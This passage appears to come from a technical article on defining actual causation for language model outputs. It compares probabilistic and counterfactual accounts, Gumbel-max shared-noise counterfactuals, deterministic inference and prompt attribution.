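$$P(\text{shatters} \mid \text{Suzy throws}) = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.545$$

$$P(\text{shatters} \mid \text{Suzy doesn't throw}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

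Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though it lowered the probability of shattering from 81% to 54.5% by replacing a good shot with a poor one.

In the other case, they throw at the same time, and Suzy's rock hits while Billy's misses. Billy's throw raised the probability that the bottle would shatter from 50% to 95%, but it didn't cause the shattering. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer calls such an event a fizzler, because it could have produced the outcome but the process it started failed to do so.

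Lewis proposed a more careful account in 1986, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. An event $E$ causally depends on an event $C$ if:

- both occurred
- at the time of $C$, the probability of $E$ was $x$
- if $C$ had not occurred, the probability of $E$ at that time would have been at most $y$
- $x$ is much greater than $y$

Dependence is enough for causation, but it isn't necessary. $C$ is a cause of $E$ if a chain of dependence leads from $C$ to $E$. This handles the preemption case. By the time Suzy's rock is in the air, Billy has already decided not to throw. The rock would probably not have been there without her throw, and without the rock there, the bottle would almost certainly have survived, because Billy was no longer going to throw. The shattering depends on the rock's flight and the flight depends on the throw, so the throw is a cause.

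The chain doesn't help with other kinds of preemption, or with events that raise an effect's probability without causing it, like Billy's missed throw, as Lewis acknowledged. The difference between Billy's throw and Suzy's arose after both had thrown, so any definition that compares only the probabilities at the time of the throws will miss it.

### Fenton-Glynn's definition

*A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) combines probability raising with the structure of the original Halpern-Pearl definition. In its notation, $P(\varphi \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability that $\varphi$ would have if an intervention set $X$ to $x$. This can differ from an ordinary conditional probability. For example, a low barometer reading is evidence of a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not make a storm more probable.

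$X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets these conditions:

- PC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
- PC2: One can divide the variables that the model explains into a set $Z$, which includes $X$, and a set $W$ of all the others, and find values $w'$ for $W$ and an alternative value $x'$ for $X$, so that both inequalities below hold.
- PC3: $X$ contains no idle parts, meaning parts that one could drop without changing the probabilities in PC2.

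$$\text{(a)}\quad P(\varphi \mid do(X = x,\, W = w')) > P(\varphi \mid do(X = x',\, W = w'))$$

$$\text{(b)}\quad P(\varphi \mid do(X = x,\, W = w',\, Z' = z^*)) > P(\varphi \mid do(X = x',\, W = w')) \;\text{ for every subset } Z' \text{ of } Z$$

We can think of $Z$ as the route from the cause to the effect and $W$ as the background. Inequality (a) means that the candidate cause raises the probability of the outcome against that background. Inequality (b) means that it still does so when we take into account what actually happened along the route.

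In the preemption case, we put Billy's throw in the background and hold it at its actual value, which is that he doesn't throw. The probability of shattering is then 0.5 with Suzy's throw and 0.01 without it, assuming a 1% chance that the bottle breaks for some other reason. The model has no variables between her throw and the bottle, so (b) adds nothing. Her throw is therefore a cause, although it lowered the probability of shattering overall.

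The fizzler needs the extra variables for whose rock hit. Suppose the bottle shatters with probability 0.95 if one rock hits it and 0.01 if none does. Suzy's rock hit and Billy's missed. There are two places to put Billy's miss:

- If the miss is part of the background, (a) fails. With Suzy's hit held fixed too, the probability of shattering is 0.95 whether or not Billy throws.
- If the miss is part of the route from Billy's throw, (b) fails. With his throw and his miss, the probability is 0.95. Without his throw it is 0.9505, because the model includes a tiny chance of his rock hitting the bottle even if he doesn't throw it.

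So Billy's throw is not a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches these results with a simplified version of the definition, in which $W$ stays at its actual values. Allowing other values, as the full definition does, would not make Billy's throw a cause, because a throw that misses never makes the bottle more likely to shatter than no throw. But his throw would wrongly count as a cause in a model with variables only for the throws and the bottle.

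Because (b) uses what actually happened along the route, it avoids a counterexample to a similar, earlier definition in Twardy and Korb's *Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths* (2011). That definition covers causal relevance more broadly, including factors that lower the probability of an outcome, and it checks the route using the variables' original probabilities instead of their actual values. In Fenton-Glynn's counterexample, a crime boss orders a henchman to kill a police chief. Given the order, the henchman shoots with probability 0.9, and if he shoots, he kills the chief with probability 0.5. In fact, neither he nor a rival's backup assassin shoots, and the chief dies of an unrelated heart attack. The order plainly didn't cause the death. But if the henchman keeps his original 0.9 probability of shooting, the order still raises the probability of death from about 0 to 0.45,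 so Twardy and Korb's definition counts it as relevant. If we hold fixed that he didn't shoot, the order makes no difference to that probability.

A language model's chain of thought can fizzle in the same way. Suppose, in the two-note example, that the notes affect the answer only by getting the model to cite them in its reasoning. With both notes in the prompt, the reasoning cites them in 87.5% of runs, and the model then practically always answers B. When the reasoning doesn't cite them, B has a probability of 0.20, with or without the notes. This gives the usual figure for both notes:

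$$0.875 \times 1 + 0.125 \times 0.20 = 0.90$$

Now take a run in which the reasoning did not cite the notes and the model answered B anyway. Given that reasoning, B had a probability of 0.20, exactly as it would have had without the notes. Under Fenton-Glynn's definition the notes didn't cause this B, although they would be a cause in most other runs on the same prompt. Someone who looked only at the prompt and the answer would get this run wrong. (The verdict also depends on the assumption that the notes have no other route to the answer, which is easy to stipulate and much harder to establish.)

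### Causes and their alternatives

Whether a factor raised the probability of an outcome can depend on the alternative it is compared with. In another of Fenton-Glynn's examples, a patient recovers with probability 0.1 after no medicine, 0.9 after one dose and 0.5 after two doses. The doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. Compared with no medicine, the two doses caused the recovery, but compared with one dose, the patient recovered despite them. As first stated, his definition counts the two doses as a cause, because it requires only that some alternative be worse. He therefore revises it so that a causal claim names the alternative. Two doses rather than none then count as a cause of the recovery, but two doses rather than one do not.

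The alternative to a note recommending B could be no note, a note about something else, or a note recommending A. Each might give B a different probability, so "the note caused the answer" is incomplete without a stated alternative.

Fenton-Glynn also lets the effect have an alternative. For "$x$ rather than $x'$ caused $\varphi$ rather than $\varphi'$" to be true, $x$ must make $\varphi$ more probable than $x'$ does, and $x'$ must make $\varphi'$ more probable than $x$ does. In the earlier example, the instruction that the model must choose an answer doubled the probabilities of both B and A and ruled out declining. Removing the instruction makes declining more probable, so the instruction caused the model to answer B rather than decline. It did not cause the model to answer B rather than A, because removing it makes A less probable. Hitchcock's screening-off condition gave the same result.

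The two accounts disagree when the language model answers A with both notes in the prompt. Under the bare screening-off condition, the notes explain why it answered A rather than B. Fenton-Glynn's definition avoids this conclusion, at least when the causal model includes nothing between the notes and the answer, because the notes lower the probability of A.

### One note out of two

Both notes were present when the language model originally answered B. To determine whether the first note was a cause, we can use a causal model with variables for the two notes, a "Thank you" that has no effect, and the answer.

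| Candidate cause | Probability of B with it | Without it | Cause under Fenton-Glynn's definition | Dependence in Lewis's sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first note (second note stays) | 0.90 | 0.85 | yes | no |
| both notes | 0.90 | 0.20 | yes | yes |
| "Thank you" | 0.90 | 0.90 | no | no |

Under Fenton-Glynn's definition, any increase is enough, so each note is a cause. The pair is also a cause. AC3 does not allow a pair to be a cause if one of its members already is, but PC3 excludes only idle parts, and neither note is idle. The two notes plus "Thank you" would fail PC3 because "Thank you" is idle.

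Lewis requires the probability to be much greater. His definition gives no figure, but 0.90 is not much greater than 0.85 on any ordinary reading. A chain of dependence through events inside the network might still connect the note to the answer, but the variables here don't include any such events. The pair easily meets Lewis's requirement.

Neither treatment is entirely satisfactory. If a definition sets no minimum change in probability, a prompt of 100,000 tokens could have tens of thousands of causes. In a real network, deleting almost any token changes the probability of B slightly, and any decrease, even from 0.9000 to 0.8999, makes that token a cause.

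Lewis's requirement rules these out, but it puts the first note in the same category as a stray comma, even though the note would have raised the probability of B from 0.20 to 0.85 in a prompt without the second note. Fenton-Glynn's full definition allows that comparison, because $W$ can take non-actual values, but it returns only a yes or a no, so it doesn't distinguish a gain of 0.65 from a gain of 0.0001. An investigator would do better to report both gains for each note, 0.05 with the other note in place and 0.65 without it.

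Calling the pair of notes a cause, but neither note a cause by itself, is close to what the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition implies for the match and the lightning. However, that definition counts the match and the lightning each as part of a cause.

### What might have happened

One could also drop the probabilities and consider only which outcomes were possible. In Beckers (2025), *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, an equation can return a set of possible values and not just one. But-for dependence then splits into two relations. Suppose $X$ was $x$ and $Y$ was $y$. There may be an alternative $x'$ for which one of these is true:

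- If $X$ had been $x'$, $Y$ would certainly have been different.
- If $X$ had been $x'$, $Y$ might have been different.

Without chance, "would" and "might" counterfactuals are equivalent. With chance, Beckers uses "might" to define counterfactual dependence, arguing that changing a cause need only make it possible for the effect to change. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) similarly distinguishes actions that certainly cause an effect from actions that possibly cause it.

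To evaluate what might have happened, Beckers assumes that an equation keeps its actual output if its inputs stay the same. If any input changes, the equation can produce any value it allows for the new inputs. For example, if a patient doesn't recover after receiving one of two treatments that each sometimes work, the patient might have recovered with the other treatment.

For a language model, almost any part of the prompt passes the "might" test. At each step of generation, the input is the prefix, and the possible outputs are the tokens with a probability above zero. Without truncation, that means the whole vocabulary, because the softmax function never returns exactly zero. Suppose the model gave its answer, B, as a single token. Without "Thank you" in the prompt, the input would have been different, and any token could have followed it, including A. The model might therefore have answered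 A, so "Thank you" passes the test, and a comma would pass for the same reason.

But the model also gives B some probability on every prompt, even one with neither note, so no change to the prompt would certainly have produced a different answer. Nothing, not even the two notes together, passes the "would certainly" test.

In this kind of model, an input has an effect only if changing it changes the set of possible values. That set is the same for every prompt, so by this standard "Thank you" has no effect, and neither do the notes. Leaving "Thank you" out of the equation's inputs for that reason would mean leaving out the notes too.

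Under Beckers's full definition, $X = x$ is an actual cause of $Y = y$ if $Y = y$ counterfactually depends on $X = x$ in some structural simplification of the model. Roughly, one simplifies a model by deleting some of its causal links and leaving open what their influence would have been. In the original rock-throwing case, one can delete the link from "Billy hits" to the bottle. The bottle then shatters if Suzy hits it, and otherwise may or may not shatter. Without Suzy's throw the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. No permitted deletion creates such a dependence on Billy's throw, so his throw is not a cause.

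This handles preemption well, but it doesn't help with "Thank you". The definition allows a simplification that deletes no links, so every model is a simplification of itself. Anything that passes the "might" test in the original model is therefore an actual cause, and further simplifications can only add more causes. The problem is that the set of possible values is the same whether A is very unlikely or very likely. Beckers plans to extend the account to models with probabilities, which might solve this.

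Truncated sampling changes the situation, because it sets some probabilities to exactly zero. Suppose that the probabilities in the two-note example are those before truncation, that the answer is a single token, and that the program uses top-p sampling. The possible answers are then:

| Notes in the prompt | No truncation | p = 0.88 | p = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both | A or B | B | B |
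| either one alone | A or B | A or B | B |
| neither | A or B | A or B | A |

With $p$ at 0.88, the "might" test gives sensible results. Each note passes because the model might have answered A without it. "Thank you" fails because the model would still have answered B without it, and no permitted simplification of this small model makes it pass. But nothing passes the "would certainly" test.

When $p$ is 0.75, the outcome no longer depends on chance, and the example has the same structure as the forest fire example. Removing either note alone would change nothing, but removing both would certainly have produced A. Under the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition, the pair of notes is the cause, and each note is part of a cause. Under Beckers's full definition, each note is a cause by itself, because one can delete the link from the other note.

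The network computes the same probabilities in all three columns. Only the cutoff differs, and it determines whether the first note passes the "might" test. The sampler can reasonably affect the result, since it is part of the mechanism that produced the answer. But an engineer can't use this test to learn how much the notes influenced the model, because the result also depends on $p$.

Truncation also helps less when the model reasons at length before it answers. Deleting "Thank you" changes the prefix at every later step, and the sampled token could differ at any step where two or more tokens survive truncation. If any of the possible sequences leads to A, the model might have answered A, so "Thank you" counts as a cause. Several thousand tokens of reasoning will often allow such a sequence, so a useful definition for long completions almost has to include probabilities.

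### Criteria for an actual cause

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no analysis of actual causation is widely believed to capture all of people's intuitions, and the intuitions may not even be consistent. The definitions agree on enough, though, to give a list of criteria for the claim that some factor caused a particular answer:

1. The factor was present, and the model did give that answer.
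2. The factor made a difference to the answer or to its probability. If it changed the probability, the claim should include by how much.
3. The test allows for backups and duplicates, so that a factor isn't dismissed just because something else would have done the same job.
4. The test excludes factors that could have produced the answer but whose influence came to nothing on this occasion.
5. The cause is minimal, with no idle parts.
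6. The claim states its contrasts: what would have been there in place of the factor, and which other answer is the alternative.

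## Would the answer have differed under the same random draw?

Definitions of an actual cause are clearest to apply when the conditions determine the outcome. In the two-note example, the prompt and the sampling noise together determine whether the model answers A or B, but the prompt alone does not. An investigator can therefore ask whether the model would still have answered B without the notes, given the same sampling noise. This is a shared-noise counterfactual. A fresh-draw counterfactual draws new noise after the notes are removed, so it gives only the probability of each answer.

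The two kinds of counterfactual can give very different results, and researchers disagree about which one describes what a language model would have done.

### Three ways to describe the sampler

The sampler is usually a deterministic program and can be described as one. Its pseudo-random number generator starts from a seed, a number that may come from the computer's clock. The seed, the prompt and the weights together determine every token. Anyone who knows the seed can change the prompt, rerun the program with the same seed, and see what the model would have written. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, calls this description the literal interpretation.

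Beckers prefers an idealized interpretation in which the draw is pure chance. The causal model then contains only the prompt and the tokens. Each token has a probability given everything before it, and nothing else determines which token comes out.

Chatzi and colleagues take a position between these two, as does *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024). Both include the noise in their causal models, as the literal interpretation does, but they assume a particular mathematical sampler, chosen for its properties. If nobody recorded the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text.

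The choice of sampler matters because two samplers with identical token probabilities can produce different tokens when the prompt changes but the random draw stays the same. Suppose the tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model draws B. If a different prompt had changed the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, whether the model would still have drawn B depends on the sampler.

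| Sampler | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| inverse transform, order A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| inverse transform, order B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| fresh draw | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The method described earlier, which lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, is called inverse-transform sampling. In the order A, B, C, the token B originally covers 0.5 to 0.8, so the random number was in that range. After the change, C covers 0.5 to 1, so the same number gives C for certain. But if B comes first on the line, it covers 0 to 0.3 both before and after the change, and the model would certainly have drawn B again. The order of tokens in a vocabulary is arbitrary, so it seems a poor basis for deciding what caused an answer.

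### Gumbel-max sampling

A Gumbel-max sampler generates a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary at each step. It adds each number to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + g_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the $g_i$ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-\exp(-x))$. With this kind of noise, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. (At a temperature other than 1, the sampler multiplies the noise by the temperature.)

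The figure of 0.77 is the chance that B wins after the change, given that it won before. For B to win both times, its noise must be high enough to beat A when A has probability 0.5 and C when C has probability 0.5. The chance of that is the same as B's chance of winning a single draw where A, B and C have weights of 5, 3 and 5, which is 3/13, or 0.23. B wins the original draw with probability 0.30, so we divide 0.23 by 0.30 to get 0.77.

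A has no chance at all. It lost to B when its probability was 0.5, so it can't beat B with the same noise now that its probability is only 0.2. This is an instance of a property called counterfactual stability. If the model actually drew token $t$, a different token $t'$ could have replaced it only if

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(t')}{P_{\text{old}}(t')} > \frac{P_{\text{new}}(t)}{P_{\text{old}}(t)}$$

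In other words, the change must have favoured $t'$ more than $t$. In Chatzi and colleagues' two-token example, if A had a probability of 0.6 and was sampled, it would still have been sampled had a change raised its probability to 0.7. This matches the intuition that making something more likely wouldn't have prevented it.

When nobody recorded the noise, the text still limits what it could have been, because each token in the text must have had the highest total at its step. Ravfogel and colleagues use this to reconstruct the noise one token at a time:

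1. Run the model on the prefix to get the logits.
2. Draw a value for the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$.
3. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the winning total.
4. Subtract each token's logit from its total to get its noise.

They then run the changed model with this noise, and use new noise if the counterfactual text continues past the end of the original. Many noise values are compatible with one text, so the result can vary between repetitions. In the three-token example, about 77% of repetitions would give B and 23% would give C.

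Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they need to justify using Gumbel noise, since other samplers, some of them also stable, have the same probabilities. They appeal to a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which each option has a fixed score plus random noise and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, and there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise produces softmax probabilities. Anyone who accepts Thurstone's model under these conditions must therefore use Gumbel noise. But Ravfogel and colleagues say they accept the model mainly because of precedent, and a precedent in the study of human choice is weak evidence about a computer program.

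The design of inference software provides better evidence for the assumption. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern inference engines, the programs that run language models, already use Gumbel-max because it is more efficient on graphics processors. For a model on one of these engines, Gumbel-max describes how the program actually drew the tokens.

### What shared noise reveals

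Chatzi and colleagues built a sampler that can reproduce the random numbers it used. Storing a number for every token in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory, so the sampler stores the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerates the numbers when needed. Reusing the original seed would not be enough, because they change a word in the middle of a completion by feeding the edited text back in as input. With only the seed, the generator would start again from the beginning while the text continued from the middle.

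In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a golden island and ends up alone and full of regret. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical, and the story diverged only when the captain spotted the island. This version ended happily, with Maeve reunited with a lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship, again with the original noise, changed only the last few words of the story.

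If the noise had been redrawn, nobody could have told how much of the difference between the two Maeve stories and the original came from the name. The "trusty" result is informative too, because the noise was the same and the deletion must therefore account for the different ending. But the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Changing the name changed the ending, yet it would be odd to say that Lyra's regret happened because of her name. A small change in probabilities altered one token, and the rest of the story was conditioned on that token.

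The researchers also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions from real users, making two replacements per answer, and regenerated the text that followed. On average, the new text was closer to the original with shared noise than with new noise, for both Llama and a second model, Ministral-8B-Instruct. This remained true under top-k and top-p sampling, although truncation removes the guarantee of counterfactual stability. With shared noise, inverse-transform sampling produced text further from the original than Gumbel-max did, but still closer than text generated with new noise.

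In another experiment, Llama generated census records of fictional people, including 114 with an income above zero. The median income was the same for men and women. The researchers then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose, so the model's treatment of sex was less neutral than it appeared from the medians. With enough fresh draws, the researchers could also have found an average effect of this kind, but they couldn't have paired each person with a counterpart generated from the same noise.

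Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model but not the prompt. For example, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then asked how the edited model would have continued sentences that the original had written. An ideal edit would have left the continuations of 500 openings from unrelated Wikipedia sentences unchanged. The counterfactual texts differed from the originals by about 10 to 15% in edit distance, and this editing method was the most precise they tested. On 75 sentences that did mention the Louvre and Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactuals moved the museum to Rome and the rest still had it in Paris. The edit also changed other details. In one sentence, the founder of the Louvre changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the date moved back by two centuries.

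These experiments illustrate why shared noise works less well for long texts: the noise is tied to positions in the text. If the counterfactual version uses one extra word early on, the noise that originally selected a noun may now apply where a verb belongs. From then on, reusing the noise does little to preserve the original's content, and the result is hard to distinguish from a fresh draw.

Recovered noise can also be used to produce improved versions of students' essays that stay close to the originals, as McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) do in *Gumbel Machine*. They infer the noise that would have led a language model to write the student's text, then reuse it with a prompt that asks for a higher or lower score. They control the similarity by multiplying the noise by an adjustable factor. On a set of essays by learners of English, their versions were closer to the originals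 and matched the requested scores more accurately than those of three other methods. No sampler produced the student's essay, so the noise here is only a way to keep two texts similar, and its usefulness for that doesn't support any claim about what would have happened.

### When the same token means something else

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that shared noise often preserves the chosen token when it should preserve the token's meaning. In their example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face the lion. The token "2" had favourable noise in the original run, so reusing that noise makes the model more likely to choose "2" again and face the lion, even though it hid from the bear.

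Their method attaches the noise to a description of the action, such as whether it is cautious or brave:

1. Classify the actual action and infer the noise behind that classification.
2. Use this noise to predict how cautious or brave the action would be in the new situation.
3. Choose an action that fits the prediction, weighting the possible actions by the model's own probabilities.

The researchers tested this on biographies generated by GPT2-XL, after altering the model's internal representation of gender. The most probable profession in the counterfactual text differed from the original profession in 4% of cases, compared with 40% when they reused token-level noise. In a second test, they changed a word in the openings of online comments, and the emotion of GPT2-XL's continuation differed in 2% of cases, compared with 32% when they reused token-level noise.

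These numbers show that the method preserves the chosen description, as intended. They don't establish that the model would have kept the same profession, because the method is designed to bypass the mechanism that picks the tokens. The result also depends heavily on the description chosen, so someone who cares about courage and someone who cares about honesty will get different counterfactuals for the same action.

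The problem in the bear example is still serious for anyone explaining answers given as labels. If an edit to the prompt also swaps the order of two options, the label "B" stands for the other answer. Shared noise will then tend to preserve the letter, even though the investigator wants to know whether the recommendation changed.

### The case for fresh draws

Beckers argues that shared noise is the wrong starting point. Suppose a sampler takes its seed from the current time, and someone runs the model on a Tuesday. On the literal interpretation, "What would the model have answered if the prompt had been different?" and "What would it have answered if the prompt had been different and it had been Wednesday?" can have completely different answers, even though the day is irrelevant to what the user wants to know. Computer scientists avoid the same problem when they interpret programs that use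 randomness by treating the probabilities as part of the program's meaning and ignoring how the machine generates its random numbers.

He then proves that, on the idealized interpretation, the counterfactual probabilities for a different prompt are just the ordinary ones. He uses the rule from his account of actual causation, with probabilities added: a variable keeps its actual value unless one of its inputs changes, in which case it follows its usual probabilities for the new inputs. The proof has three steps:

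1. The prompt is among the inputs to every token in the completion.
2. So if the prompt had been different in any way, every token would have had different inputs.
3. So every token would have followed its usual probabilities given the new prompt and the tokens before it.

In symbols, with $x$ and $y$ for the actual prompt and output, $x^*$ for the changed prompt, and asterisks marking what would have happened:

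$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid X = x,\, Y = y,\, X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*)$$

The actual output $y$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so it doesn't affect what would have happened. This makes it easy to generate counterfactuals by submitting the changed prompt repeatedly, without access to the sampler.

By contrast, the probabilities alone don't determine the shared-noise counterfactuals, as Beckers shows with an example. Here it is with numbers. A model answers B with probability 0.3 on the actual prompt and would do so with probability 0.5 on a changed prompt. It actually answered B. Two possible samplers fit these facts:

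| What the noise does | Share of noise, sampler 1 | Share of noise, sampler 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gives B on both prompts | 0 | 0.3 |
| gives B only on the actual prompt | 0.3 | 0 |
| gives B only on the changed prompt | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| gives A on both prompts | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The changed prompt would certainly have turned this B into an A with sampler 1, and certainly have left it a B with sampler 2. Running the model a million times on each prompt would not reveal which sampler it uses.

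Beckers sees shared noise as a bias towards outputs that resemble the original, which is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. It is harmful, for example, when searching for a counterfactual explanation (a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different output), because it makes such changes harder to find.

He also shows how to add counterfactual stability to fresh draws without assuming Gumbel noise, by excluding the tokens that stability rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the three-token example, this excludes A and gives B a probability of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Gumbel-max gives B 0.77, so most of the increase over B's original 0.3 comes from the Gumbel noise rather than from stability.

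But Pona and colleagues argue that counterfactuals should average out to the model's ordinary behaviour. If we take all the runs on the original prompt and work out what each would have produced on the changed prompt, the overall frequencies should match the changed prompt's probabilities. Gumbel-max meets this requirement, but Beckers's version of stability does not. It produces the three tokens 10%, 26% and 64% of the time, when the correct figures are 20%, 30% and 50%.

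### The case for shared noise

The Tuesday argument is convincing about what users usually mean, but someone investigating one particular run may mean something different. If you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, most people would say you would have won, because placing the bet would not have affected the toss. Similarly, the prompt doesn't affect the random numbers.

Beckers's own rule supports this conclusion if the causal model includes the random numbers. Changing the prompt doesn't change the random numbers' inputs, so they keep their actual values. His result depends on leaving them out, which he does because he thinks the intended meaning of a language model is a set of probabilities. That is a good reason when the question is about the model, but less clearly so when it is about a single event that the random numbers helped to produce.

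The problem with "Thank you" in the two-note example also returns with fresh draws. Under Beckers's rule, there would be a 10% chance of A without those words, even though they have no effect. With shared noise, the answer would certainly have been B.

### The two notes again

Suppose the answer in the two-note example is a single token, and the sampler picks B whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below B's probability. With only two options, Gumbel-max gives the same results. The model answered B with both notes present, so the random number was below 0.90.

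| Random number | Both notes | One note | No notes | Share of the runs that answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.20 | B | B | B | 22% |
| 0.20 to 0.85 | B | B | A | 72% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | B | A | A | 6% |

In 22% of the runs that answer B, the model would have answered B without either note. In 72%, it needed at least one note and either was enough, so the notes overdetermined the answer. In the remaining 6%, it needed both, so each note was a but-for cause. If the random number was 0.37, for example, the run is in the second group and has the same structure as the forest fire with the match and the lightning.

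This is much more informative than "the notes raised the probability from 0.20 to 0.90" because it divides runs that look identical from outside into three groups with different causes. An investigator who doesn't know the random number can't tell which group a run belongs to, but can say how likely each group is.

The next table gives the probability that the answer would have changed from B to A under each of the two kinds of counterfactual. The last column shows the range of values that different samplers could produce from the example's probabilities.

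| Change to the prompt | Shared noise | Fresh draw | Possible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| remove "Thank you" | 0 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.11 |
| remove one note | 0.056 | 0.15 | 0.056 to 0.17 |
| remove both notes | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.89 |

The choice of sampler hardly matters for the two notes together, because under any sampler there is at least a 78% chance that the model would have answered A without them. Beckers's example, in which the probabilities didn't narrow down what would have happened at all, doesn't apply to large effects like this one.

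For a single note, the fresh-draw figure is almost three times the shared-noise figure. Most of the 0.15 is unrelated to the note, since a new draw would give A one time in ten even with both notes in place. Subtracting that 0.10 from 0.15 leaves 0.05, the amount by which the note raised the probability of B. An investigator who reports how often the answer changes after an edit should therefore also report how often it changes when the same prompt runs again.

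Sorting runs into these three groups is harder when the model reasons before answering, because thousands of random numbers then contribute to the answer and removing a note can change the reasoning at any point. The groups still exist in principle, but finding out which one a run belongs to requires rerunning the model with the recorded noise.

### Can anyone replay a run?

Beckers doubts that the literal interpretation is usable in practice, because a language model keeps no record of the steps in its computation. Chatzi and colleagues' sampler solves this problem for the random numbers. But Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed controls only the sampling, and reproducing the logits is a separate problem.

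The logits can vary because the other requests in a batch affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order affects the rounding. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in different orders and got 102 different totals. If exactly the same set of requests arrived again, the server would produce the same logits, but no user controls what other people send. On the literal interpretation, one user's request could be a but-for cause of a token in another user's answer.

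Mixture-of-experts models can have a further dependence of this kind. Each token passes through only a few of the network's specialized parts, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the parts available to one user's token can depend on the demand from other users' texts at that moment.

These effects can be large enough to change the output. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different completions, even under greedy decoding, which involves no sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites work in which outputs varied even with a temperature of zero, a fixed seed and one request at a time. OpenAI has offered users a seed setting and a code that helps them track changes to its system, but according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company warns that identical requests may still get slightly different outputs.

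Karvonen and colleagues measured how much a known seed helps in checking whether a company that runs a model for others is running the one it advertises. A verifier recomputes the logits for the company's output on a trusted copy of the model, adds the same Gumbel noise, and compares the tokens. More than 98% matched. Where they differed, typically only two or three tokens were possible.

This helps someone who wants to establish what noise produced a given text. It helps less with a full replay, because the verifier predicts each token from the company's actual text, so one mismatch doesn't affect the next prediction. In a free-running replay, a single mismatch can change the rest of the text. If 2% of tokens mismatched independently, only about 2% of replays would reproduce a 200-token answer exactly.

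Engineers can remove the numerical variation by making the order of addition independent of the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B this way, with about 61.5% overhead. The developers of SGLang, a widely used inference engine, reduced the overhead to about 34%, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the result as a robust, high-throughput way to get deterministic output. *Vosti* (2026) explains that the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier computations must also supply the same inputs each time.

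The overhead of producing repeatable output fell further during 2026. *CoRun* (2026) controls the sizes of the computations instead of making every operation independent of the batch, and it processes 15 to 324% more text in the same time than the batch-independent approach. The system in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tested on Llama-3.1-70B and a Qwen model, takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an engine with its standard settings, while the deterministic modes it was compared with take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens at full speed and then verifies them, so the overhead applies only to requests that need repeatable output. Choosing requests this way suits planned tests better than incidents, since nobody knows in advance which run will need an explanation.

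An operator who uses such a system and stores the generator's states can therefore rerun an incident exactly, then remove one note and see whether the answer changes under the same noise. Outside users of a commercial model usually have neither the states nor control over the server. They can only estimate fresh-draw counterfactuals, by submitting the changed prompt many times and counting the answers.

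## Assigning credit to parts of a long prompt

Submitting a changed prompt many times and counting the answers is slow when there are hundreds of passages to test. Most attribution methods instead keep the completion the model produced, change the prompt, and compute how probable the same completion would have been. This takes one pass through the network, because the program feeds in the original tokens and doesn't sample new ones. The result is a score for each part of the prompt, which may be a word, a sentence or a whole document.

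### Scoring a fixed completion

Let $v(S)$ be the probability of the completion $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ when the prompt contains the question $q$ and only the parts in the set $S$:

$$v(S) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} P(y_t \mid q,\, S,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

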